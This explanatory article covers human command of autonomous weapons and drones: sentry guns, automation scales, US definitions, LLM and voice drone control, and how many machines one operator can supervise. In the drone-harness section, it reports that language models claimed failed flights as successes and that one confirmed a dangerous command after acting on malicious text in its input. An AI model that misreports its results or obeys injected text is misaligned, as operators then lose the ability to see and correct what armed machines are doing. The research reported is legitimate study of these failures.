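# Human command and autonomous replacement in weapons and other sensor-rich systems

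## What is the difference between commanding a machine and being replaced by it?

People operate weapons, vehicles and other machines in two broad ways. In one, a person orders an action through a human-machine interface (the hardware and software that send orders to the machine and show what it senses and does), and the machine carries it out. In the other, a person switches the machine on, and it then reads its sensors, selects actions and performs them without further orders. Many systems mix the two. Engineers, armed forces and lawyers have each developed their own terms for the mixture, and these terms only partly overlap.

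The SGR-A1 sentry gun can illustrate the difference between commanding a machine and being replaced by it. It is a stationary machine gun with cameras and heat and motion detectors, which the South Korean manufacturer Samsung Techwin developed to guard the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between South Korea and North Korea. Consider three hypothetical settings that use the same barrel, cameras and ammunition. In the manual setting, a soldier watches the video, aims the gun and fires it. In the approval setting, software detects an intruder and keeps the gun trained on the person, but the gun fires only if a soldier approves the shot. In the automatic setting, the software also fires the gun, without a soldier's approval.

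Whether the real SGR-A1 has the automatic setting is in dispute. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008) says that either a soldier or the robot itself can fire the gun. In *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), Velez-Green judged the reports of self-firing reliable. He also cited a 2007 remark by the head of the Samsung team that a human, not the robot, should make the ultimate decision about shooting. This is weak evidence, because the remark is equally consistent with a gun that cannot fire by itself. Samsung denied that the gun could do so. The company said in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman repeated in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". A Human Rights Watch photo caption (2012) says that the gun can fire provided a human grants the command. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in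 weapon systems* (2017), the gun can reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over. But as Velez-Green points out, neither Samsung nor South Korea could comfortably have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots on the border.

Even the SGR-A1's service record is unclear. Army Technology reported a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the Korean Demilitarized Zone, but SIPRI says the 1953 armistice prevented such guns from ever being fielded there, and lists the SGR-A1 as retired by 2017.

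### Command and control

In everyday speech, commanding a machine can mean anything from setting its task to steering it, but armed forces distinguish command from control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian Defence Force, which lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority and accountability, which a commander has, and decision-making and leadership, which are things a commander does. The Australians define control more narrowly, as "the authority exercised by a commander over part of the activities of subordinate organisations". Its purpose is to ensure that orders are carried out.

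Command of a machine is the authority to set its aims, limits and acceptable risk, together with responsibility for the result. Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop what it is doing. An officer who orders a sentry gun to cover one stretch of fence from dusk to dawn, and who will answer for what it does there, has command of it, while the soldier operating it with a joystick has control.

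Mission command is a decentralised form of command. The commander states an intent (the purpose of the operation, its broad method and how things should stand at the end), sets a threshold for risk, and lets subordinates decide how to act, on the principle of "what not how". Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within those bounds. Because they know the purpose, they can respond to a changed situation without waiting for new orders. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea back some 150 years to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. NATO has since adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command, though Western armies differ considerably in how they practise it.

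Machines fit this scheme awkwardly. Following an earlier analysis, Hepworth and colleagues judge that a machine can clearly meet only one of the principles Western armies list most often, risk acceptance, because software can quantify a risk and act on it. They answer "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, and "no" for mutual trust, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. They nonetheless argue that "meaningful human command" is a better standard for military machines than the more familiar "meaningful human control".

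A person can let a machine fire a gun and still command it, as long as someone chose the gun's sector, its hours and its rules for what counts as a target, and will answer for the outcome. Replacement concerns the tasks a person used to perform, which machines take over one at a time.

### Replacement happens step by step

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps of an attack: detecting an object, identifying it, tracking it, selecting it for attack, striking it and assessing the damage. Designers can automate any of these steps without automating the others.

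Sentry guns automate the early steps of targeting. According to SIPRI, the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean firm DODAAM, can supposedly detect and lock on to a human-sized target at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. Sentry guns' ability to identify targets is much cruder, because they recognise people chiefly by heat and motion. They cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, although the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender.

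With most guided missiles, a person finds and chooses the target, and the software only steers the missile to it. Operators of the British Dual-Mode Brimstone can instead assign it an area and a type of target, and the missile searches the area for a match. The Predator drones that Lin and colleagues described in 2008 navigated themselves to a set of coordinates, while an operator on another continent decided whether to release a missile.

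A few weapons automate the whole process of engaging a target. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against missiles, searches, detects, tracks, evaluates the threat, fires and checks whether it destroyed the target. All 17 active protection systems that SIPRI catalogued, which shoot down projectiles aimed at armoured vehicles, also go from detection to interception without human help. They have to, because a crew member could not approve shots fast enough. Even a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds, which is too little time for human approval, could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away.

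### Two scales of automation

Engineers met the same problem under water. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate the manipulators and sensors of remote undersea vehicles. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in 2000, it runs as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
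2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It does everything and takes no account of the person.

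A single automation level can't show that a system automates some tasks more than others. A sentry gun, for example, may search for intruders at level 10 but shoot at level 1. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divide the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and acting) and give each its own level.

Neither scale predicts how well a crew will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions match real-life observations poorly. The scales are still useful for sorting designs.

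### The loop and the American definitions

Public debate mostly uses coarser terms. A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs their approval for each action, *on the loop* if it acts by itself while they watch and can veto or stop it, and *out of the loop* if they have no role after switching it on.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose revision the White House ordered in 2026, contains the most commonly cited definitions of weapon autonomy:

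- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

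In American usage, a supervised weapon is therefore still autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal and policy analysis from 2026, roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The table classifies the sentry gun in each of these vocabularies. The automatic setting needs two columns because its classification depends on whether anybody is watching.

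| | Manual | Approval | Automatic, supervised | Automatic, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Soldier, through the cameras | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysing it | Soldier | Software, then soldier | Software | Software |
| Deciding to shoot | Soldier | Soldier | Software, subject to veto | Software |
| Acting | Soldier | Software aims; either may fire | Software | Software |
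| Level of the decision to shoot | 1 | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 | 7 to 10 |
| Place of the person | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| US term | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |

Two of the cells each group together different arrangements. The approval setting is at level 4 if the soldier has to press the fire button, which is how Samsung described the SGR-A1, and at level 5 if the soldier's approval releases the software to shoot. The supervised setting is at level 6 only if the gun gives warning and leaves time for a veto. Velez-Green, who favours supervised guns for the DMZ, concedes that an operator would probably not foresee a wrongful shot, and could disable the gun only after it had attacked the wrong person. That is closer to level 7, although the term "on the loop" covers both levels.

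The United States also draws the line at selecting the target rather than firing the weapon, which many readers would not expect. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The operator only has to select the target, which can be a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

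Even this is hard to apply when targets move. Just Security describes a drone swarm on its way to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether an operator or the software selected those targets.

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* makes a different distinction, between weapons that apply force in response to sensor inputs and weapons whose operator sets the specific place and moment of the strike. This distinction shows more clearly than the American terms that the person who switches on a sensor-triggered gun cannot know exactly whom it will hit or when.

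### Why "fully autonomous" describes a use

"Fully autonomous" is a poor label for a machine because it describes one function, or a chain of functions, in a particular use. The Phalanx runs the whole kill chain, but Lin and colleagues note that it operates in full-auto mode only as a last defence against incoming missiles and does not go looking for enemies.

A software setting can move the same hardware from one class to another. DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to run the entire sequence alone, including a spoken challenge to the intruder. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a manual input that permits it to fire. In the second, an operator supervises and can override. In the third, nobody supervises in real time.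 DODAAM said that all its customers at the time used the first mode.

A rule can keep a human in command even without a lock. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that design and operating procedure together keep a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. That fairly describes how the weapon is used, but the Pentagon also considers what it was built to do, and when reviewing new systems it counts a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous.

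A missile's classification can also depend on how its crew uses it. The U.S. Department of Defense counts some missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics meant to ensure that the seeker, when it turns on, will find only the targets the operator selected. If a crew fired the same missile into a wide area in the hope that it would find something, that basis for the classification would no longer apply.

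Where the weapon is used also matters. Velez-Green explains that Samsung's engineers could program the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy because the zone is so heavily fortified that civilians are absent. People had decided in advance who was an enemy by closing the zone. Along the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross are no military threat, the same program would attack civilians. The gun would be no worse at identifying people there than in Korea, but the human judgement that made such crude identification tolerable would be missing.

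The SGR-A1 would look the same from the outside whether or not its software could fire it, which helps to explain why the argument over the gun has lasted.

### What many sensors add

In the approval setting, the machine proposes a target and the soldier decides. The soldier's command is less secure when the system is sensor-rich, meaning that its actions depend on combining many sensor readings, usually more than a person could follow unaided.

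Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, using software that assigns each sensor a degree of credibility. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot outside a suspected safe house. The robot combines sounds, images, ground movement and temperature to estimate how many people are inside, then adds reports from drones overhead to estimate how many of them are fighters. The operator receives a probability that depends on a long series of weightings somebody chose earlier.

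Armed forces have a strong reason to let machines filter sensor data. Around 2010 an average of 68 people worked with each American Predator drone, most of them to analyse its data, according to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*, and the Air Force was planning an imaging system with 368 sensors. The Pentagon was therefore exploring sensors that would transmit only the few minutes in which a target appeared and leave out 19 hours of empty desert. Such a sensor determines what the analysts see, even though it doesn't select targets or fire weapons. Hepworth and colleagues similarly argue that software that merges many sensor streams into a common picture for commanders can influence which course of action they choose, even though it doesn't recommend one.

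The sentry gun has a small version of the same problem. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes how the SGR-A1 uses a low-light camera and pattern recognition to distinguish humans from animals and other objects. If it mistakes a crawling man for a deer, the soldier gets no alert and has nothing to approve or refuse. If it mistakes a deer for a man, the soldier gets an alert and has to notice the error on the screen. In both cases the soldier is in the loop for the shot, but the software has already done the acquiring and most of the analysing. To check its work, the soldier would have to take back the job the gun took over and watch the raw video.

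## How does an operator's action become a machine's effect?

In the sentry gun's approval setting, the soldier presses a fire button, which sends a signal to software. The software interprets the signal and checks whether the gun may fire. If it may, a mechanism fires the gun, and the screen shows what happened. Most orders to machines pass through the same five stages: input, interpretation, checks, execution and feedback. An error at any stage can make the effect (the change the machine makes in the world) differ from what the person intended.

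### One order from start to finish

Suppose an operator in charge of five drones sees a rescue helicopter coming and says, "Drone two, stop what you are doing," wanting the drone to hover where it is. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, built and tested software for spoken orders like this.

When an operator speaks a command, a microphone picks up the voice along with wind and rotor noise, and a speech-recognition program transcribes the words. "Two" easily comes out as "too". In the researchers' logs, "red" became "read", "show feed" became "Sophie", and an order for drone four to zoom in became "Drone person". A button avoids these errors, although the operator can still press the wrong one.

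A language model small enough to run on a local computer then converts the transcript into a record with four entries: an action, the drone or team it is for, any details such as a location, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The action must be one of 13 on a fixed list, and the addressee one of nine. When the model corrects "drone too" to "drone two", it lowers the confidence score by at least 0.1. The list includes two actions that mean stopping in everyday speech: "suspend", which makes the drone hover, and "abort", which ends the mission and makes the drone return or land. The system often confused them, so a drone told to "stop" may fly home even if the software transcribed every word correctly.

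The software then rejects any order the drone can't perform in its present state, such as landing when it is already on the ground. It carries out an order if the confidence score is above an upper threshold, asks the operator to confirm if the score is somewhat lower, and asks for a repeat if it is lower still. Critical orders such as "abort" need confirmation at any score, so if the software misreads a hover order as an abort, the operator can refuse it. The opposite mistake is more likely to go uncaught. Because hovering looks harmless, the software may make the drone hover without asking for confirmation when the operator wants it to come home.

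The researchers ran 10,000 trials with synthetic voices in 11 accents, and left out the addressee in 15% of the orders to imitate an overloaded operator. The system got both the action and the addressee right in 70% of trials with clean audio and 63% with added noise. Without the correction of sound-alike words, the figures were 51% and 42%. The correction also cut the proportion of critical commands carried out in error from 32% to 7% in clean audio and from 41% to 15% in noise, though the goal was close to zero. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, so a trained crew with good microphones might do better. But the results don't support Ameri and colleagues' conclusion that such speech control can be "practical and safe", because the system got three orders in ten wrong even with clean audio, and the researchers flew no drones.

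There is evidence from flights on execution and feedback. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) connected large language models to ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots. The autopilot stabilises the aircraft hundreds of times a second, while the language model issues a command every few seconds, such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A server between them checks that the sender has permission to give commands and not merely to read data, that the altitude and speed are within bounds, and that the destination lies inside a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. In 110 simulated trials of missions that would have crossed the geofence, the models declined 48 and the server blocked the other 62.

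Such checks stop forbidden actions, but they don't catch permitted actions that the operator never wanted. A geofence can keep a drone out of an airport, but it can't detect that the operator meant the house next door. It also matters who confirms a dangerous command. In this design, the server sent its "are you sure?" message to the language model, and no person saw it. A model acting on malicious text in its input confirmed the command.

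Execution can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the order. Ramos Silva and Burke asked models to hold a drone in place for about ten seconds. The hold came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, and it ended before eight seconds in 53, because a language model has no clock. Eight of the eleven models had a pass rate of at least 90% on six routine ArduPilot missions when the scoring ignored hold time, but only one did when the scoring included it.

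Feedback to the operator often hid these failures. Of 124 flights that failed, the models reported 62 as successes. In 34 of those cases, the false claim originated with the model. In five, the server had wrongly reported the mission complete. In the other 23, the server had sent a true message that reads as if the job were done, most often the word "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore scored every flight from the aircraft's records, a second source that an operator reading "success" on a screen usually lacks.

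A weapon's feedback can also mislead by appearing to confirm a wrong target. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an operator who enters a target's coordinates through a menu. The weapon system responds with its own coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage. Comparing the two sets of coordinates is useful if they come from different evidence, but if both come from the same faulty map, they will agree and both be wrong. Puscas also names three properties that an operator needs from such a system: observability (its status is visible), predictability (its behaviour is understandable) and directability (the operator can influence it). A false report of success takes away observability, so the operator has no reason to intervene even if they still can.

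### From thumb sticks to waypoints

The more abstract an operator's order, the more choices the machine makes, because its software has to fill in whatever the order omits. Moving a control stick specifies most of what an aircraft does in the next instant, whereas the order "check the houses" specifies little beyond a purpose.

The small first-person-view drones that both armies fly in Ukraine sit near the bottom of this ladder. The pilot wears video goggles and steers with two thumb sticks. Software on the drone balances the motors, but the pilot chooses the route, speed and target using slightly delayed video.

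The position error is the drone's speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 metres a second, a half-second video delay means the drone is 15 metres ahead of the position shown in the video. If the operator then takes a quarter of a second to react and the command takes a tenth of a second to travel back, the drone responds 0.85 seconds after the moment in the picture. By then it has flown 25.5 metres, and a truck crossing its path at 10 metres a second has moved 8.5 metres.

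Delay also encourages oversteering, because by the time the picture looks right, the pilot has already steered too far. William Ferrell, who studied remote manipulator arms in the 1960s, found that people cope with delay by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and moving again. A pilot can do the same with a hovering drone but not with one diving at 30 metres a second, which is one reason designers hand the last seconds of an attack to onboard software.

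Fly-by-wire puts computers between the stick and the control surfaces even when the pilot is sitting in the aircraft. On the Airbus A320 airliner, the sidestick has no mechanical connection to the wings or tail. Pulling it back commands the aircraft to curve upwards at a certain rate, and computers calculate how to move the control surfaces. In their normal mode, the computers keep the load below 2.5 times gravity and the bank angle below 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing gave pilots more authority on the 777, where the controls become heavier near the limits but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them. The same hand movement can therefore have different effects in the two aircraft, or in the same aircraft at different times. Certain sensor failures switch off some of the A320's protections, and a pull that was safe a minute earlier can then stall it.

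On the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter, a crew member can aim the 30-millimetre cannon under the nose by turning their head. Sensors in the cockpit measure where the helmet is pointing, motors swing the cannon to match, and a computer corrects the aim for range and the helicopter's motion. The crew member picks the target by looking at it and pulls a trigger to fire. The machine only controls where the gun points, but an error in aim can kill the wrong people. If the helmet sight and the gun are out of alignment by one degree, the rounds land about 17 metres to one side at a range of a kilometre.

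With some rifle sights, the user decides whom to shoot and agrees to the shot, but software determines when the rifle fires. With SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, the user locks the sight on to a target and holds the trigger down, and the rifle fires only when the sight calculates that the bullet will hit. The American company TrackingPoint sold rifles on the same principle from 2013. Before the rifle fires, the target may raise his hands or a bystander may step into the line of fire, so the user has to keep watching and release the trigger if anything changes.

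The user of a computer-aided rifle depends on calculations that the shooter can't check while aiming. In 2015 the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger changed the ballistic settings of a TrackingPoint rifle through its wireless connection, making it hit a different target from the one the shooter had marked. They couldn't make it fire, because someone still had to pull the trigger.

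With waypoints, the operator marks points on a map instead of steering, and the autopilot chooses the heading, bank and throttle to reach them. Operators often prefer this. Puscas summarises studies of reconnaissance drones which found that operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared where the camera was and had little interest in the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, so designers looked for interfaces that removed those controls. Mistakes can also be harder to notice with waypoints. A clumsy hand on a stick causes a wobble that the pilot sees at once, but if a waypoint's latitude is wrong by 0.01 degrees, the aircraft flies smoothly to a place 1.1 kilometres from the right one.

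### Designating a target

When an operator designates a target for an uncrewed aircraft, the aircraft handles both the flying and the weapon launch. The clearest recent cases involve collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that air forces intend to fly alongside crewed ones.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, which Anduril builds for the U.S. Air Force, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account, quoted in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the company's software received a target track (a running estimate of where an object is and how it is moving), an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. The target existed only as data, so the test showed that an operator's order could lead to a real launch, but not whether the aircraft would have found a real enemy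 or whether the missile would have hit one.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. It also quotes a general saying that they can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the operator decides to fire a missile at a particular target and the software decides the details of the launch. How much is left to the software then depends on the parameters, which the announcement doesn't describe. Permission to fire at one track within the next ten seconds leaves it very little to decide, but if it may fire at that track whenever a good shot arises in the next ten minutes, it has to judge whether circumstances have changed.

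In December 2025, an Australian test of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat used a real target. Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, advertised the mission as a showcase of the aircraft's "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". In Boeing's own list of steps, however, an operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 in flight. A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, and the aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

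The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the missile destroyed the target. Three aircraft divided the work in the test. The uncrewed MQ-28 moved into position and launched the missile, but it neither found the target nor decided to attack it.

### Calling plays from a cockpit

An operator who designates a target orders one act. Delegation interfaces let the operator order a whole task and decide how much of it to spell out. Miller and Parasuraman described this idea in a 2007 paper on flexible interaction between people and automation. They modelled it on sports teams, which can call a practised play by name because every player already knows the steps. Playbook, their prototype for planning drone missions, gave the operator and the software a shared breakdown of each task into subtasks.

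A play for watching a road, for example, contains a flight to the road, a pattern to fly above it, a direction for the camera and a rule for what to report. The operator can call the play and leave all of that to the software, or can fix a single item, such as keeping north of the river, and let the software plan the rest around it. The advantage over a fixed level of automation is that the operator can be specific where it matters and brief elsewhere. However, an operator who calls the play by name alone saves effort but knows less about what the aircraft will do.

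In American tests since October 2025, pilots have sent orders of roughly this kind from fighter cockpits. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) and TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describe the earliest. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) covers two more, and D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports the most recent. The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics jet that stands in for the new collaborative aircraft.

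| Test | What the pilot ordered | What the drone's software did | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, F-22 and MQ-20 (TWZ) | A mock mission, by tablet | Flew it | General Atomics paid for the test, and the mission was hypothetical |
| Early 2026, F-22 and MQ-20 (The Aviationist) | Manoeuvres, new waypoints, patrols and attacks on simulated threats | Flew them | The threats were simulated |
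| Announced May 2026, F-35 and MQ-20 (The Aviationist) | Manoeuvres and new waypoints, by tablet | Flew them and sent back the positions of other aircraft | The F-35 was on the ground when its pilot sent the commands |
| October 2026, F-22 and YFQ-44A (D'Urso) | "High-level tactical directives" | Chose and flew the manoeuvres, and performed simulated combat tasks | One drone, and no real combat task |

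Together these tests show that a fighter pilot can send tasks to an uncrewed jet and that the jet will fly them. The makers claim much more. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, called the F-35 test "the beginning of operational readiness". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a pilot sending commands from a parked aircraft, and The Aviationist could not establish whether the F-35 then joined the drone in the air.

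Atwood recalled in 2024 that when he flew in a jet with a tablet as the interface, it was "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about where the drone was and what it was doing. A pilot that busy will tend to give shorter and more abstract orders, which leave more choices to the drone. TWZ reports that Lockheed Martin's John Clark, who then headed the company's advanced projects division, thought a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not the final design.

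Soldiers on foot may get a similar interface in a headset. In October 2025 Anduril unveiled EagleEye, a helmet display that the company says will show soldiers where friends and enemies are and let them give drones tasks without looking down at a screen. The product announcement is evidence of what Anduril intends to build, but it doesn't establish how well soldiers can command drones with it.

### Orders in plain language

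An operator can call a play only if somebody has already written it. Language models remove that restriction because they can turn an order nobody anticipated into a plan.

*SkySim* (2026) describes a simulator in which a user can direct three drones by typing "Form a triangle around the center". The software adds the drones' current positions and fixed rules, such as staying at least half a metre above the ground, and sends everything to Google's Gemini model. Gemini returns three sets of coordinates. If the response is late or badly formed, the drones hold their previous positions.

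The six-word order doesn't specify the triangle's size, height, orientation or centre, or which drone goes to which corner, so the model has to supply all of these. The half-metre rule would catch a triangle that is too low, but no rule checks that it is centred on the right point.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) goes further by letting the operator state only a worry: "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". The system plans a search for several drones, examines their video and sends back the location of anything it detects, with the supporting camera frames. Its developers ran 255 simulated missions covering four types of incident. The frames help the operator spot false alarms, such as a sunset in a window that the software reported as a fire. They don't help when the software misses a fire, because it then sends no frame. The sentry gun had the same weakness when it mistook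 a crawling man for a deer.

Results so far favour language models that work within ordinary software. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four simulated swarm missions and found that purpose-built planning tools and automatic safeguards made them substantially more robust. The amount of text a model generated did not predict how reliably it performed. Ramos Silva and Burke also flew two real quadcopters with models from five companies. All ten pairings of company and aircraft eventually completed a mission the models had not seen before, over twenty attempts in all. The aircraft flew in netted cages at no more than 2 metres a second, with a safety pilot holding a switch that could cut the motors. Language models can fly real drones from plain-language requests, but these flights provide little evidence about fast aircraft in the open.

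The number of choices a machine makes is also a poor measure of how much they matter. The SMASH sight chooses only the instant of firing, but that choice may kill someone, while the dozen choices *SkySim*'s model makes in a simulator can't hurt anyone. A person can also give an abstract order and still closely control the result by attaching limits to it. Under mission command, Hepworth and colleagues note, officers state an intent but also settle roles, set constraints and monitor progress. A sentence typed to a drone swarm conveys the intent, but unless the interface asks for roles, constraints and monitoring, the software supplies them itself or operates without them.

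In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for fleets of autonomous vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in ordinary words, without clicking through menus. He also wanted the human to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. These are aims, and the announcement contains no results.

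OpenAI joined two companies competing to build voice-controlled swarm software for the military, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. It is hard to keep translation separate from operation and targeting. Even when told "stop what you are doing", Ameri and colleagues' software had to choose between hovering and going home. If a commander says "hit the launcher by the river" and there are two launchers, software that translates the order into one set of coordinates has picked the target. Ameri and colleagues' design would ask the operator whenever more than one drone fits an order. The same rule for targets would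 let the commander choose, but would add another exchange in the middle of an attack.

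## How many machines can one person supervise, and how well?

Each confirmation or correction takes an operator's time, which has to be divided among all the machines that operator supervises. Engineers use the term supervisory control for this arrangement, in which a person sets goals and watches while each machine steers itself from moment to moment. Armed forces want it because drones take so many people to run. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2019 that military drones needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software that helps people supervise complex operations. In trials for the agency's CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, at times without communications or GPS.

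The number of machines one person supervises means little without a measure of how well that person supervises them, because someone can nominally supervise any number of machines without monitoring them.

### The fan-out formula

Roboticists estimate the limit, which they call fan-out, from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to bring it back up. The number of machines is then:

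N = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to help six other drones for 20 seconds each before returning to it, so N is 7.

Seven drones is the upper limit, because supervising them would leave the operator no idle time. To find out when performance starts to fail, Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 U.S. Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than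 70% of the time. In the drone example, each aircraft takes up 20 of every 140 seconds, or about 14% of the operator's time. Five drones would take up 71%, so the practical maximum is four.

The formula also assumes that the drones need help in turn and never two at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

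N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, N falls from 7 to 4. But the waiting time depends on the number of drones. If drones need help at random times, and the length of each intervention varies as standard queueing models assume, a drone waits about 11 seconds on average in a team of four and 32 seconds in a team of seven. The revised formula also counts a drone's wait as time taken from the operator, who may be helping another drone. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

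### Drones that wait unnoticed

Queues were the smaller part of the problem. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or members of an officer training programme. The drones started with a complete plan, and the participants had to reroute them when threats or targets changed and, in most versions, arm and fire their weapons. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

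The longest waits came from problems the participant hadn't noticed, such as a drone circling because nobody had told it to fire, or one flying into a threat area. These waits averaged 264 seconds, against 35 seconds when a drone waited for the participant to finish with another. They made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The software recorded no other activity by the participant during unnoticed waits, but it relied on mouse clicks, so it may have counted someone searching the map for trouble as idle. Even so, this is a problem for anyone who plans crews by adding up busy minutes, since a drone can go without help while its operator has time to give it.

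Each participant used one of four planning aids. The simplest was a table of times and targets, and another showed the same information as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated aid armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% with automatic firing and by as much as 67% with the other aids. Automatic firing saved work, but someone still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong. The suggestions backfired because participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and built up long queues late in the harder session. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough.

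Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models tend to overestimate how many machines one person can supervise because their variables mix up the robot's capability with the person's behaviour. For instance, an interaction time of 20 seconds could reflect a clumsy robot or a tired operator. Perkins also objects that the models assume a person deals with only one robot at a time, which doesn't hold for swarms.

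### One commander and a hundred robots

An operator who gives one order to thirty robots spends a single interaction time on all of them. DARPA's OFFSET programme (2017–2021) used this principle to let one person direct a swarm of small drones and wheeled rovers through a mock town.

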